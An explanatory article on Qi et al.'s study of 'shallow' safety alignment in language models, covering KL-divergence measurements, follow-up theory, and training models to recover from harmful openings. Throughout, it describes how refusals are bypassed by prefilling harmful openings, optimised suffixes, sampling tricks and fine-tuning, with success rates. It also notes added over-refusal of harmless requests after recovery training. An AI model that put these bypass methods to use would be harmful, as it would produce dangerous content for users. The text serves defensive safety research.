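# Qi et al. 2024: why safety alignment is only a few tokens deep

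## What the paper claims, and the background to it

Safety alignment is the part of a language model's training in which developers teach it to refuse harmful requests. It works well when people simply ask for something harmful, but fairly easy tricks can defeat it: writing the first words of the answer for the model, appending an optimised string of characters to the request, drawing many answers under unusual sampling settings, or training the model a little further on a few examples. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2025) argues that these weaknesses share an underlying cause, which it calls shallow safety alignment. On this account, safety training mainly changes the first few words of an answer, and after those words the model behaves much as it did before the training.

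Five of the eight authors worked at Princeton University and three (Xiao Ma, Subhrajit Roy and Ahmad Beirami) at Google DeepMind. Qi and colleagues posted the first version of the paper on 10 June 2024 and presented the final one in April 2025 at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine-learning conference. ICLR (2025) gave it one of three Outstanding Paper awards. The awards committee started with 36 papers that had either a recommendation from an area chair or exceptional scores from reviewers.

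### How a model writes an answer

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, each a word or a piece of a word. Given a request and whatever part of the answer already exists, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary as the next one. The software around the model picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Nothing in this loop approves or rejects the answer as a whole. If $x$ is the request, $y_1, \dots, y_n$ are the tokens of the answer and $\pi$ is the model, the probability of the complete answer is a product:

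$$\pi(y \mid x) = \pi(y_1 \mid x) \times \pi(y_2 \mid x, y_1) \times \dots \times \pi(y_n \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{n-1})$$

Each factor is the conditional probability of a token given the tokens before it. The calculation is the same whether the model chose those earlier tokens or a person typed them in.

Developers first train a model on a very large body of text to predict the next token. The resulting base model makes a poor assistant. According to *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023), it may repeat the question, invent further questions, or add context instead of answering. Two further kinds of training turn it into an aligned model, one that is helpful and refuses harmful requests. In supervised fine-tuning, developers give the model example requests with good answers and adjust it to make those answers more probable. In preference training, they adjust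 it towards answers that people prefer. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a second model, trained on human judgements, scores the answers.

Qi et al. (2024) uses "safety" narrowly, to mean the refusal of harmful instructions. Alignment in general is the effort to make a model behave in line with human values and intentions, and *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023), an earlier paper with the same lead author, gives such refusal as one example. None of the 2024 paper's experiments tests, for example, whether a model is honest or pursues the goals its developers intended.

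### A model that is safe for one token

Qi and colleagues explain the claim with an extreme case. Take a harmful request $x$ and a harmful answer $h$, and split the answer into its first token $h_1$ and everything after it, $h_{>1}$. Suppose that training pushes the probability of the first token to 0 and leaves the probability of the rest at 1:

$$\pi(h \mid x) = \pi(h_1 \mid x) \times \pi(h_{>1} \mid x, h_1) = 0 \times 1 = 0$$

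The harmful answer now has probability zero, so anyone who tests the model by sending the request and reading the reply will never see it. But the probabilities after the first token have not changed. If $h_1$ gets into the answer by some other route, the first factor no longer applies, and the rest of the harmful answer follows with certainty.

Suppose an answer can open in only two ways, by refusing or by complying. The base model opens by complying with probability 0.80 and then continues to comply with probability 0.96, so the probability of a harmful answer is about 0.77. Safety training cuts the first number to 0.01 but the second only to 0.95. The probability of a harmful answer falls to 0.0095, so the model looks safe. But a person who types in the complying opening still gets the rest of the harmful answer 95% of the time. No real model has exactly these values, but the same thing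 happens with less extreme ones.

Deep safety alignment would make a model unlikely to continue a harmful answer, however much of it had already been written. In the paper's notation, $\pi(h_{>k} \mid x, h_{\le k})$ should stay low for every number $k$ of harmful tokens so far, or at least up to a large $k$. Qi et al. build a model of this kind by training it on answers that begin harmfully and then switch to a refusal. They also design a loss, the quantity that training minimises, to protect the first few tokens during further training. "Depth" here means position in the answer, not a layer of the neural network. The paper acknowledges that safety may have other kinds of depth, such as how well it survives later changes to the model.

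### KL divergence

To find out how shallow a real model is, one has to compare its next-token probabilities with those of its base model, position by position. The paper uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another. For distributions $P$ and $Q$ over the same outcomes $i$ it is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_i P(i) \ln \frac{P(i)}{Q(i)}$$

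The divergence is measured in nats when it is computed with natural logarithms. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as $P$ puts more probability on outcomes that are unlikely under $Q$. Here $P$ is the aligned model's distribution and $Q$ is the base model's, both given the same request and the same answer so far.

The imaginary model from before will do as an example. At the first token the aligned model refuses or complies with probabilities 0.99 and 0.01, the base model with 0.20 and 0.80:

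$$0.99 \ln \frac{0.99}{0.20} + 0.01 \ln \frac{0.01}{0.80} \approx 1.583 - 0.044 \approx 1.54 \text{ nats}$$

At a later token, with the harmful answer under way, the probabilities are 0.05 and 0.95 for the aligned model against 0.04 and 0.96 for the base model:

$$0.05 \ln \frac{0.05}{0.04} + 0.95 \ln \frac{0.95}{0.96} \approx 0.0112 - 0.0099 \approx 0.001 \text{ nats}$$

The second figure is less than a thousandth of the first. A real calculation covers the whole vocabulary instead of two outcomes, but shallow alignment would produce the same pattern, with a large divergence at the start of a harmful answer and very little afterwards.

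The measure isn't symmetric (swapping the two models at the first token gives about 3.19 nats), so readers need to know which model is $P$ to interpret the results. A high value shows that training changed the model at that position but, as Qi and colleagues point out, can't show whether the change was towards safety. To determine that, they need to test what the model writes.

### What others had already found

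The suspicion that alignment is shallow predates this paper. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis: a model learns nearly all its knowledge and abilities in its first, text-prediction stage, and alignment teaches it which format to use when talking to people. They trained a 65-billion-parameter base model on just 1,000 carefully chosen examples, with no preference training. Human raters judged its answers as good as GPT-4's or better in 43% of cases. Only 13 of the 1,000 examples contained a full or partial refusal, yet the model responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive test requests, though to only 6 of the 10 with malicious intent.

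The hypothesis is still disputed. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) points out that such results show superficial methods work to some degree, but not how much of alignment is superficial. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) objects that "knowledge" and "capabilities" were never precisely defined, so supporters and critics have been arguing about different things. Qi and colleagues present their work as evidence for the hypothesis, but their own claim doesn't depend on all of it, since it covers only refusals. Their claim is specific enough to check because it says where in the answer the aligned model should stop differing from the base model.

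Lin and colleagues had already compared aligned and base models token by token. They had an aligned model answer 1,000 requests, always choosing the most probable token, and then checked how the base model ranked each of those tokens in the same context. For Llama-2-7B and its chat version, 77.7% of the tokens were the base model's first choice, and 92.2% were among its top three. The tokens that the base model ranked lower were mostly stylistic, along with safety disclaimers and words of refusal. The KL divergence between the two models fell as the answer went on. Lin and colleagues used these results to question whether alignment training is necessary, and showed that a base model prompted with three worked examples and some instructions could rival aligned models.

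That result doesn't show that safety is shallow, because the earlier study compared the models on text where agreement can be harmless. Once an aligned model has opened with a refusal, the base model will tend to continue it as a refusal too. Qi and colleagues compare the models on harmful answers, where agreement at the later tokens means that the aligned model is about as likely to continue the harmful answer as a model with no safety training. They then connect the pattern to particular attacks and try to remove it through training, neither of which the earlier study attempted.

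The same lopsidedness appears in training unrelated to safety or chat. Zhang and Wu (2024), in *Dissecting Learning and Forgetting in Language Model Finetuning*, trained three models on up to a million abstracts of biomedical papers. To see what the models had learned, they had ChatGPT rewrite test documents so that only the topic, only the style or only the facts changed, and compared the models' probabilities for the original and rewritten versions. The shift towards biomedical topics and academic style was strongest in roughly the first ten tokens of a document, and a few thousand abstracts were enough to produce it. The models learned facts slowly and about evenly across positions. This makes it plausible that further training in general mostly affects predictions at the start of a text whenever a simple change of manner is enough, and that refusing is one such change. This is only an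 analogy, though, because the models were trained on biomedical abstracts rather than refusals and had no preference training.

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) had explained that an agreeable opening gets a model to comply because text prediction strongly favours continuing a response over abruptly reversing it. Qi and colleagues acknowledge that this attack and other well-known ones exploited the effect before their paper named it. They add the argument that safety training leaves this tendency almost unchanged after the first few tokens, and they extend the same explanation to fine-tuning attacks.

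Wei and colleagues also described a failure that fits the idea of shallow alignment much less well. Sometimes a request comes in a form that the model learned to read from its general training text but never met in safety training. The model may then not refuse even at the first token, so the depth of its refusals matters little. Qi et al. state in their introduction that shallow alignment does not explain every vulnerability, although the conference abstract says it "universally" contributes to the attacks listed there, which is a stronger claim than the June 2024 wording. Prateek Mittal, one of the project's two leaders at Princeton, told O'Regan (2025), in *Why it’s so easy to jailbreak AI chatbots*, that robust defences need deep alignment but that deep alignment alone will not be enough.

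### The models and the test

Nearly all the paper's experiments use two families of small open models, Meta's Llama-2-7B and Google's Gemma-7B, each with about seven billion parameters (the network's adjustable numbers). Both companies released a base model and an aligned version, Llama-2-7B-Chat and Gemma-7B-IT, and the KL comparison requires full access to both. Qi and colleagues chose these families because, in 2024, they considered their safety training the closest among open models to what companies applied to their leading proprietary systems.

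The harmful requests come from HEx-PHI, a benchmark that grew out of the 2023 fine-tuning study. Qi and colleagues sorted the uses that Meta and OpenAI prohibit into 11 categories and collected 30 requests for each, 330 in all. For experiments that need a harmful answer to work from, Qi et al. (2024) generated one per request with a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo whose refusals they had removed by fine-tuning. They call this set Harmful HEx-PHI.

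GPT-4 receives the request and the model's answer, and scores the answer from 1 to 5, where 5 is the most harmful. The share of answers that score 5 is called the harmfulness rate when the model is not under attack and the attack success rate when it is. An answer that scores 4 counts as safe, so the paper's percentages leave out much of what a stricter reader might call partial compliance.

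## How alignment depth was measured, and why training leaves it shallow

Aligned models tend to refuse in the same few words. On the HEx-PHI requests, Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its answers with "I cannot" or "I apologize", and Gemma-7B-1.1-IT began 96.7% with "I am unable". Qi and colleagues call these openings refusal prefixes. To see how much of a model's safety depends on these prefixes, they began the base models' answers with them and let the models continue. The table shows how often the base models' answers were harmful.

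| Opening supplied | Llama-2-7B base | Gemma-7B base |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| "I cannot" | 16.4% | 8.7% |
| "I apologize" | 14.4% | 14.1% |
| "I am unable" | 8.1% | 3.9% |
| "I cannot fulfill" | 5.4% | 2.7% |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |

With no opening supplied, the aligned Llama gave no harmful answers, and the aligned Gemma answered harmfully 2.1% of the time. Gemma's base model did so slightly less often when its answers began with a supplied five-word apology. Qi and colleagues attribute this to base models having already learned from ordinary text that people who begin by refusing rarely go on to do what they refused.

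Safety training could therefore score almost perfectly on this benchmark by only making a few openings very likely. The experiment doesn't show that safety training works this way in practice, since a much more thoroughly trained model would also pass.

### Comparing the models along a harmful answer

To find out whether real training takes the shortcut, Qi and colleagues compared each aligned model with its base model on the answers in Harmful HEx-PHI. Both models receive a request and compute probabilities for the first token of the answer. The KL divergence between the two sets of probabilities is the value at position one. Both models then receive the request plus the harmful answer's actual first token, regardless of which token they rated most likely, and compute probabilities for the second. This continues along the answer, and averaging over the 330 answers gives one value per position.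 The models don't generate their own answers because an aligned model would refuse at the first token, and its behaviour deep inside a harmful answer could not be measured.

For both Llama and Gemma, the KL divergence is high over the first few tokens and much lower after that. Qi and colleagues conclude from this that current safety training probably exploits the shortcut.

KL divergence doesn't show the direction of a change, but this matters mainly for the high values at the start of the curve, and the conclusion is based on the low values that follow.

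A low divergence at each token can also hide a large change in behavior. Suppose that at every token of a harmful answer the base model has a 0.01% chance of breaking off into a refusal, and that training raises this to 1%. The divergence at each token is only about 0.036 nats, which would be hard to see on a graph. But over 100 tokens, the chance of breaking off at some point rises from about 1% to about 63%. Ruling this out requires letting the model continue from a harmful opening and reading the result.

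It is also unclear how much the pattern has to do with safety. Lin and colleagues had seen a similar decay on ordinary requests, so part of the curve may reflect how chat training changes the start of any answer. Qi and colleagues' graph has no harmless answers for comparison. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) made a similar comparison in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning*. At each position they counted "base-favoured" tokens, which the base model gives a higher probability than the aligned model does. The count fell from about 45 at the start to 35 after the fifteenth token in harmful contexts, and from about 30 to 25 in harmless ones. The two models differed more on harmful text, but the difference shrank with position on both kinds of text.

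These counts need some care because Bach and colleagues compared the Llama-3.1 base model with the aligned version of Llama-3, which is not an exact match. They also treat tokens favoured by the base model as signs of unfinished safety training, which doesn't follow from the definition. Each model's probabilities sum to one, so the base model must favour some tokens wherever the two models differ. The most frequent of these tokens were punctuation, formatting and common words.

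The original curve covers only Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B. Bach and colleagues found the same shape in Llama-3.1-8B, where the divergence fell steeply, from about 1.8 to 0.5, but was still well above zero at later tokens.

They also tested whether the later differences between the two models favour safety. While Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was writing, they lowered the score of each token the base model favoured, in proportion to the gap between the two models, which exaggerated whatever alignment training had changed. With the first four tokens of a compliant answer already in place, this cut the attack success rate from 47.5% to 0.2%. So the differences that remain after the fourth token seem to favour safety but are too weak to stop the attack on their own. Four tokens is still very early in an answer, however. A version of the penalty built into training, tested against longer openings, cut the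 rate from 90.1% to 14.8% on the same model but only from 85.9% to 44.3% on Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct.

### Why training changes mostly the opening

Qi and colleagues argue that alignment stays shallow because standard training doesn't explicitly encourage depth. In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates answers people wrote, and people don't naturally write answers that give the first step of something harmful and then refuse. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the reward depends on answers the model produces. Once the model has learned to refuse at the first token, it almost never produces a harmful opening, so it receives almost no penalty for what it would have written next.

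They give this account in a few sentences and don't test it directly. The account also leaves out direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common method that trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers with no separate reward model. In safety training the rejected answer is often a complete harmful one, so the training data does include harmful text at late positions. Three later papers offer fuller explanations. All three concern the gradient, which specifies how to change each of the model's parameters to improve its score on the training objective. If a position in the answer contributes little to the gradient, training does little to change the model's behaviour there.

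#### Later tokens may no longer affect harm

Young (2026), in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, analyses training that minimises expected harm plus a penalty for moving away from the base model. A harm function scores each complete answer between 0 and 1. Let $h_t$ be the expected harm of the finished answer once its first $t$ tokens are known:

$$h_t = \mathbb{E}[\text{Harm}(y) \mid y_1, \dots, y_t]$$

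Young proves that the gradient of expected harm is a sum with one term per position:

$$\nabla_\theta \, \mathbb{E}[\text{Harm}(y)] = \sum_t \mathbb{E}_{y_{<t}}\left[\mathrm{Cov}\left(h_t, \nabla_\theta \log P_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t})\right)\right]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters and $P_\theta$ for its probabilities. The covariance measures whether the tokens that a parameter change would make more likely also raise expected harm. If no available token would change expected harm, the covariance is zero and that position contributes nothing. The harm horizon is Young's term for the point after which this is true at every position.

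The theorem comes with a quantity called harm information, the average variance of $h_t$ given the tokens before position $t$. Suppose that the first token alone decides whether an answer is harmful, and that it does so with probability 0.3. Before the first token, expected harm is 0.3. Afterwards it is 1 with probability 0.3 and 0 with probability 0.7, so the harm information at position one is

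$$0.3 \times (1 - 0.3)^2 + 0.7 \times (0 - 0.3)^2 = 0.147 + 0.063 = 0.21$$

Expected harm is already fixed at 0 or 1 after the first token, so every later token has harm information of 0. Training on this objective changes the first token but provides no signal to change the rest.

The result changes if the first token does not completely settle whether the answer is harmful. Suppose the model still opens harmfully with probability 0.3, but then has a 10% chance of breaking off at the second token, which makes the answer harmless. The second token then carries harm information of $0.3 \times 0.9 \times 0.1 = 0.027$, a small but nonzero signal in favour of breaking off more often. If training at the first token cuts harmful openings to 1%, the figure for the second token falls to 0.0009, a thirtieth of what it was. This illustrates Qi and colleagues' argument that a model that gets better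 at refusing immediately has fewer occasions to learn anything else.

Young concludes that standard objectives "cannot produce deep alignment, regardless of optimization quality". This holds only if the early tokens determine exactly how harmful the answer will be. Real language models give every token some probability, as Young notes, so a model always has some chance of turning back from a harmful answer, and a judge that reads the whole answer would detect this. Young's more realistic result limits a position's gradient to at most a multiple of the square root of its harm information. Under that bound, deep alignment is very slow to learn with standard objectives, but not impossible.

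Young also assumes that the harm function is known and correct, whereas developers in practice use a trained reward model that can be wrong. To connect the gradients to the KL curve, Young assumes that the weight on harm is small and, in the main result, that each position has its own parameters. Transformers, the networks behind current language models, use the same parameters at every position, so a change meant for the first token can spill over into later ones, as Young shows in an appendix. The KL divergence at late positions may then be above zero even though the model is no more likely to recover, so Young recommends also measuring the probability of a refusal at those positions. The paper is purely theoretical and reports no such measurements.

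Young proposes penalising the model whenever it fails to turn towards refusal after a harmful opening. Past the harm horizon, with a penalty of weight $\beta$, the optimal model adds $\beta$ to the log-odds of a refusal token. If the base model would produce a refusal token 1% of the time, a weight of 5 raises that to about 60%. If it would do so once in a million times, reaching even 50% takes a weight of about 13.8, and the model has to move much further from its original behaviour.

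#### Later tokens may already be predictable

Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, start from the observation that once an answer has begun as a refusal, the base model can already predict most of the rest. Supervised fine-tuning raises the score of each correct token by an amount proportional to $1 - p$, where $p$ is the probability the model already gives it. A token with probability 0.05 therefore gets a push 95 times as large as one with probability 0.99. Lyu and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, both supervised fine-tuning and DPO leave late positions close to the base model, so their argument covers the method that Qi and colleagues left out.

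Lyu and colleagues' central assumption is that after some point every next token is nearly certain, with a probability above $1 - \epsilon$ for a tiny $\epsilon$. They tested this on Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, using 256 harmful requests, each paired with a refusal and a harmful answer. The next token's probability rose sharply after the first few positions but levelled off at around 0.5. They point out that 0.5 is high for open-ended text, where many wordings would do, and describe the result as support for a "soft" version of the assumption.

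The gap is large enough to matter. The proof limits how strongly the probabilities can respond to training by a factor of $\sqrt{2\epsilon}$. That factor is 0.14 when $\epsilon$ is 0.01, but it is 1 when $\epsilon$ is 0.5, which is no limit because the quantity it bounds is always below 1. The simpler calculation gives a similar answer. If the average probability at late positions is 0.5, the average push there is also 0.5. The push on an early token can't be more than 1, so it is at most about twice the average push on a late one. That imbalance is real but seems too mild to explain the whole KL curve.

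Young's explanation and this one are compatible because they concern different kinds of training signal. They make different predictions about positions where the harm is already determined but the wording is not. Under Young's theorem, the harm score provides no gradient at these positions, but imitation training would still change them. Neither paper tests these positions separately.

Lyu and colleagues also question whether distance from the start is the right thing to measure. They placed a short harmful passage partway through a refusal and let the model continue. Llama-2-7B-Chat and Gemma-2-9B-IT then gave harmful answers more than 75% of the time. When they trained Llama-2-7B-Chat to recover from harmful openings, as Qi and colleagues propose, a 25-token harmful opening succeeded only 3.8% of the time, but a passage of the same length inside a refusal succeeded 18.4% of the time. Training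 on such inserted passages lowered the second rate to 2.7%. Models seem to follow the most recent text, and the start of an answer seems to be just the easiest place to exploit this.

#### The signal may weaken with position

Bach and colleagues argue that later tokens get weaker gradients because of their position in the sequence. In their account, early tokens have less text before them and influence everything that follows, so the parameters behind them receive contributions from many parts of the loss. They make this argument informally and give no theorem.

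This explanation is the least convincing of the three. A transformer has no separate parameters for early positions, and in supervised training the loss at each position depends on the tokens in the example, not on what the model would have written. The argument would also apply to any training on text, including pretraining, yet base models learn to predict late tokens well. Zhang and Wu's biomedical models learned facts roughly evenly across positions, which is hard to reconcile with a training signal that always fades at later positions. Their result fits better with Lyu and colleagues' view that gradients are small where the model has little left to learn.

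### Measuring depth in newer models

Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, use a measure that does have a direction. For each token $y_t$ of an unsafe answer they compare its probability before alignment training with its probability afterwards:

$$\delta_t = \log \frac{p_{\text{before}}(y_t)}{p_{\text{after}}(y_t)}$$

A positive suppression value means that alignment made the unsafe token less likely. Versions of Llama-3-8B, Qwen3-8B and Yi-1.5-9B from which others had removed the safety training were retrained with DPO. One set of models was trained with ordinary DPO, on preference pairs in random order. The other followed a three-stage curriculum from easy pairs to hard ones. Each new stage used the model from the previous stage as the reference, and DPO discourages the model being trained from moving far from that reference. Over 200 unsafe answers,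 the average suppression at positions 20 to 100 was 3.3 with ordinary DPO and 9.0 with the curriculum.

The curriculum seems to have strengthened suppression everywhere without shifting it towards later tokens, although Kumar and colleagues present the result as deeper alignment. Suppression rose 2.7-fold at positions 20 to 100, but total suppression, which includes the early tokens, rose slightly more, about threefold. Moving the reference at each stage may partly explain the overall increase, since it lets the model end up further from where it started.

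For ordinary DPO, the figure of 3.3, in natural logarithms, means that a typical unsafe token deep in the answer became about 27 times less likely, so training did change the base model there. But attacks that supplied the start of a harmful answer still succeeded 45% of the time on average across the three models, against 23% after the curriculum. This is probably because $\delta_t$ is measured on one particular harmful text, and a model can learn to avoid those exact words while still producing others that are just as harmful.

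Reasoning models further complicate the idea of depth because they write a long chain of thought before the answer, so a refusal may come thousands of tokens into the output. In *SAVeR²*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained such models by reinforcement learning, with separate rewards for recognising harmful intent, keeping both reasoning and answer free of harmful content, making the two agree, and giving useful advice. They then plotted the per-token KL divergence between the models before and after this training, which stayed high along the whole output on safety data and low on general data. The original graph lacked this comparison with harmless text.

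A high divergence curve is weaker evidence here than it looks. Before reinforcement learning, Sun and colleagues trained the models to follow a fixed pattern in which they assess a request, identify the intent, justify a judgement and then refuse. This new style of reasoning would raise the divergence at every position, whether or not the model could recover from a harmful start.

Their behavioural results are more informative. They used a benchmark that scores the reasoning and the final answer separately. One of their models, a seven-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, scored 24.6% for its reasoning and 71.8% for its answers before safety training. Reinforcement learning with a single reward for safe responses raised the answer score to 98.8% but the reasoning score only to 27.3%. With the separate rewards, the reasoning score reached 77.9% and the answer score 98.9%. The single reward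 therefore barely improved the reasoning, which comes first in the output, and this is the reverse of the pattern in Llama-2 and Gemma.

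## Answers that start badly, and training the model to recover

Qi and colleagues used prefilling to test whether an aligned model would abandon a harmful answer once it had started one, which the KL curve could not show. They gave the aligned models each request from Harmful HEx-PHI together with the first $k$ tokens of its harmful answer, and let the models write the rest. The attack success rate for Llama-2-7B-Chat was 0% with no prefilled tokens, 42.1% with 5, 51.5% with 10 and 57.0% with 40.

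Prefilling works on a shallowly aligned model because it skips the positions that safety training changed most. After $k$ prefilled tokens, the model starts generating at token $k+1$, where its probabilities are already close to the base model's, so it tends to continue the harmful answer much as the base model would.

Still, Llama-2-7B-Chat stays safe for longer than the imaginary model whose safety lasts only one token. Its attack success rate levelled off by 40 tokens and was about 48% at both 80 and 160. The base model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the same requests with no opening supplied, so the aligned model probably still resists some requests deep into an answer. Some failed attacks may be poor answers rather than refusals, though, because only answers with the highest harmfulness score count as successes.

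Adversarial suffixes fit the same account, because attackers usually optimise these strings to make an agreeable opening likely and rely on the model to continue from there. Repeated sampling fits it too. An attacker draws many answers under different settings until one doesn't begin with a refusal. If a model opens by complying 1% of the time, the chance that it does so at least once in 50 attempts is about 40%.

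### Safety recovery examples

If standard training barely changes the later tokens, an obvious remedy is to train on them directly. Qi and colleagues built triplets of a harmful request $x$, a harmful answer $h$ and a refusal $r$. They then trained Llama-2-7B-Chat to produce the refusal after the first $k$ tokens of the harmful answer, by minimising

$$\alpha \, \mathbb{E}_{(x,h,r),\,k}\left[-\log \pi_\theta(r \mid x, h_{\le k})\right] + (1-\alpha)\, \mathbb{E}_{(x',y')}\left[-\log \pi_\theta(y' \mid x')\right]$$

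The term weighted by $\alpha$ is low when the model gives the refusal a high probability despite the harmful opening. The harmful tokens serve only as context, so the model is not trained to write them. In half of the examples $k$ is 0, so they are ordinary refusals. In the rest, $k$ is equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 100.

The term weighted by $1-\alpha$ is meant to keep the model useful. Here $x'$ is a harmless request from Alpaca, a public collection of instructions, and $y'$ is the answer Llama-2-7B-Chat gave before the retraining. Qi and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.2, so the harmless data was weighted 0.8.

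The safety data consisted of only 256 triplets, whose requests did not overlap with the test sets. Training went through them ten times, for a total of 2,560 safety examples. About 1,280 of these had a harmful opening, or roughly 13 for each opening length from 1 to 100 tokens.

In a safety recovery example, a harmful answer stops partway through a sentence and a refusal follows with no transition. Neither human writers nor an already aligned model would produce such incoherent text, so developers have to splice the two parts together.

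The same oddity makes the examples effective. If the model gives the start of the refusal a probability of 0.001 after a harmful opening, the loss there is about 6.9, compared with 0.1 if the probability is 0.9. Standard safety training rarely provides such a strong training signal so late in an answer. Young's later analysis proposes penalising a model that fails to recover, and gives this kind of training some theoretical support.

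### Results on Llama-2

Qi and colleagues call the retrained model the augmented model. Its KL divergence from the base model over the later tokens of harmful answers was much higher than the original model's. It also resisted every attack better than the original, except one that the original already resisted completely. The table gives the success rates of the main attacks.

| Attack | Original | Augmented |
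|---|---|---|
| Prefilling, 5 tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Prefilling, 40 tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Optimised suffix, HEx-PHI | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Optimised suffix, AdvBench | 65.6% | 19.0% |
| Sampling settings, HEx-PHI | 54.9% | 11.3% |
| Sampling settings, MaliciousInstruct | 84.3% | 1.0% |
| Request disguised as code | 82.5% | 53.5% |

Earlier researchers introduced the suffix and sampling attacks using AdvBench and MaliciousInstruct, two sets of harmful requests. The suffix optimisation sometimes fails, so Qi and colleagues made its figures deliberately pessimistic by running it ten times against each model and averaging the three most successful runs.

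Recovery training nearly stopped prefilling, but about a fifth of the suffix attacks still worked, plausibly because a prefilled opening only affects how the answer starts, whereas a suffix stays in the request and can influence every token. The code attack held up best, as one would expect from Wei and colleagues' account of requests in forms that safety training never covered. Its success rate still fell by 29 percentage points, so either some of these answers must have become recognisably harmful partway through, or the extra training helped in some other way.

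These explanations are hard to tell apart because the experiments lack a useful control. Qi and colleagues varied the number and length of the harmful openings, but didn't report results for a model that got the same extra training with ordinary refusals alone. Some of the gains against suffixes, sampling and code could therefore come from more safety training of any kind. The evidence is much better for prefilling, because the length of the training openings made a large difference.

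The training made the model only slightly less useful. Its score on AlpacaEval, which measures how often a judge prefers the model's answers to those of an older OpenAI model, fell from 51.8 to 49.5. Scores on five tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming changed by at most 1.3 points, and some rose.

Peter Henderson, the project's other leader at Princeton, told O'Regan in 2025 that deepening alignment is "a careful balancing act", and she explained in her article that tighter constraints would sacrifice some of a chatbot's capabilities. The measured loss is smaller than these remarks suggest, but none of the paper's usefulness tests measured refusals of harmless requests that merely sound dangerous. Such refusals are the most likely way for a model trained to break off its answers to get worse.

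Qi and colleagues also had to retrain a finished model, because Meta had not released the data and methods it used to align Llama-2. They call this "inherently sub-optimal" and would have preferred to include recovery examples in the original safety training. Their results therefore show that a short round of extra training can add the ability to recover, but not how well recovery examples would work, or what drawbacks they would have, if they were included from the start.

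### How far the ability to recover extends

Qi and colleagues repeated the training with different limits on the length of the harmful openings, to test whether a model learns to turn back from harmful text in general or only within the range of lengths it saw in training. The columns show how many tokens they then prefilled.

| Longest opening in training | 5 | 10 | 20 | 40 | 80 | 160 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
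| No recovery training | 42.1% | 51.5% | 56.1% | 57.0% | 48.2% | 47.9% |
| 5 tokens | 3.0% | 8.8% | 30.6% | 41.8% | 39.1% | 40.0% |
| 25 tokens | 0.9% | 2.1% | 6.4% | 15.2% | 20.9% | 22.7% |
| 50 tokens | 1.5% | 1.5% | 4.5% | 8.5% | 14.5% | 14.8% |
| 100 tokens | 2.8% | 2.9% | 3.4% | 4.5% | 4.5% | 6.7% |

Training on openings of at most 5 tokens generalised poorly to much longer ones. It worked well at 5 tokens and fairly well at 10, but at 40 tokens the attack succeeded 41.8% of the time, not far below the 57.0% for the original model. Training on openings of up to 25 tokens generalised better, more than halving the success rate at 160 tokens, over six times the longest opening used in training. So the model learns something more general than a fixed range of positions, but its resistance weakens beyond the lengths it was trained on.

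Qi and colleagues also varied the share of safety examples that had a harmful opening. Raising it from 25% to 100% cut the success rate at 160 tokens from 14.8% to 5.2%, while the AlpacaEval score fell from 51.2 to 48.7. Even the model retrained without any examples of immediate refusal still refused every direct request, presumably because its original safety training had survived.

*Any-Depth Alignment* (Zhang, Estornell and colleagues, 2025) later tested much longer openings, prefilling up to 2,500 tokens of prepared harmful answers that averaged more than 3,500 tokens. After 500 prefilled tokens, the ordinary Gemma-2-9B-IT refused at most 1.3% of the time on each of four benchmarks. A version with recovery training refused between 47% and 61% of the time, down from about 90% after 100 tokens.

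Zhang and colleagues conclude that recovery training only pushes the point of failure deeper into the response and leads to an arms race between attackers and developers. Their results also support a more favourable reading. If the training covered roughly the first hundred tokens, as they describe the method, the trained model still recovered about half the time at five times that depth, where the original model almost never did. That is far too unreliable for a safeguard, but it suggests the training generalised well beyond the depth it covered.

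These refusal rates are not directly comparable with Qi and colleagues' attack success rates. Zhang and colleagues searched the next 50 tokens for stock refusal phrases, whereas Qi and colleagues had GPT-4 judge how harmful the answer was. An answer that drifts into harmless generalities counts as a failure under the keyword search but as safe under GPT-4's scoring. If a model apologises and then continues the harmful answer, the keyword search could count it as a refusal while GPT-4 scores it as harmful.

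Zhang and colleagues also tested Claude Sonnet 4, a commercial Anthropic model they describe as strongly and deeply aligned. Its refusal rate on AdvBench fell below 25% with 100 tokens prefilled. This shows that the weakness was not confined to small open models in 2025, but it doesn't test recovery training, because they did not train the model themselves.

Recovery training also gave uneven protection against attacks that alter the request rather than the answer. On 50 AdvBench requests, Zhang and colleagues tried one suffix attack and three methods that rewrite the request in readable language. Recovery training cut the average success rate from 47% to 12% on Llama-2-7B-Chat, but only from 76.5% to 62.5% on Gemma-2-9B-IT. About two thirds of the improvement on Gemma came from the suffix attack, which fell from 56% to 18%. The three rewriting methods still succeeded between 60% and 94%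 of the time. The broad robustness that Qi and colleagues reported may therefore be partly due to their choice of Llama-2.

There was also some sign that recovery training makes models refuse more harmless requests, which the original usefulness tests could have missed. Zhang and colleagues report that Llama-2 refused more of the requests in XSTest, a set of harmless requests containing sensitive words, after the training. But Gemma-2 refused 14.0% of them before the training and 12.8% after.

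### Detecting harm inside the model

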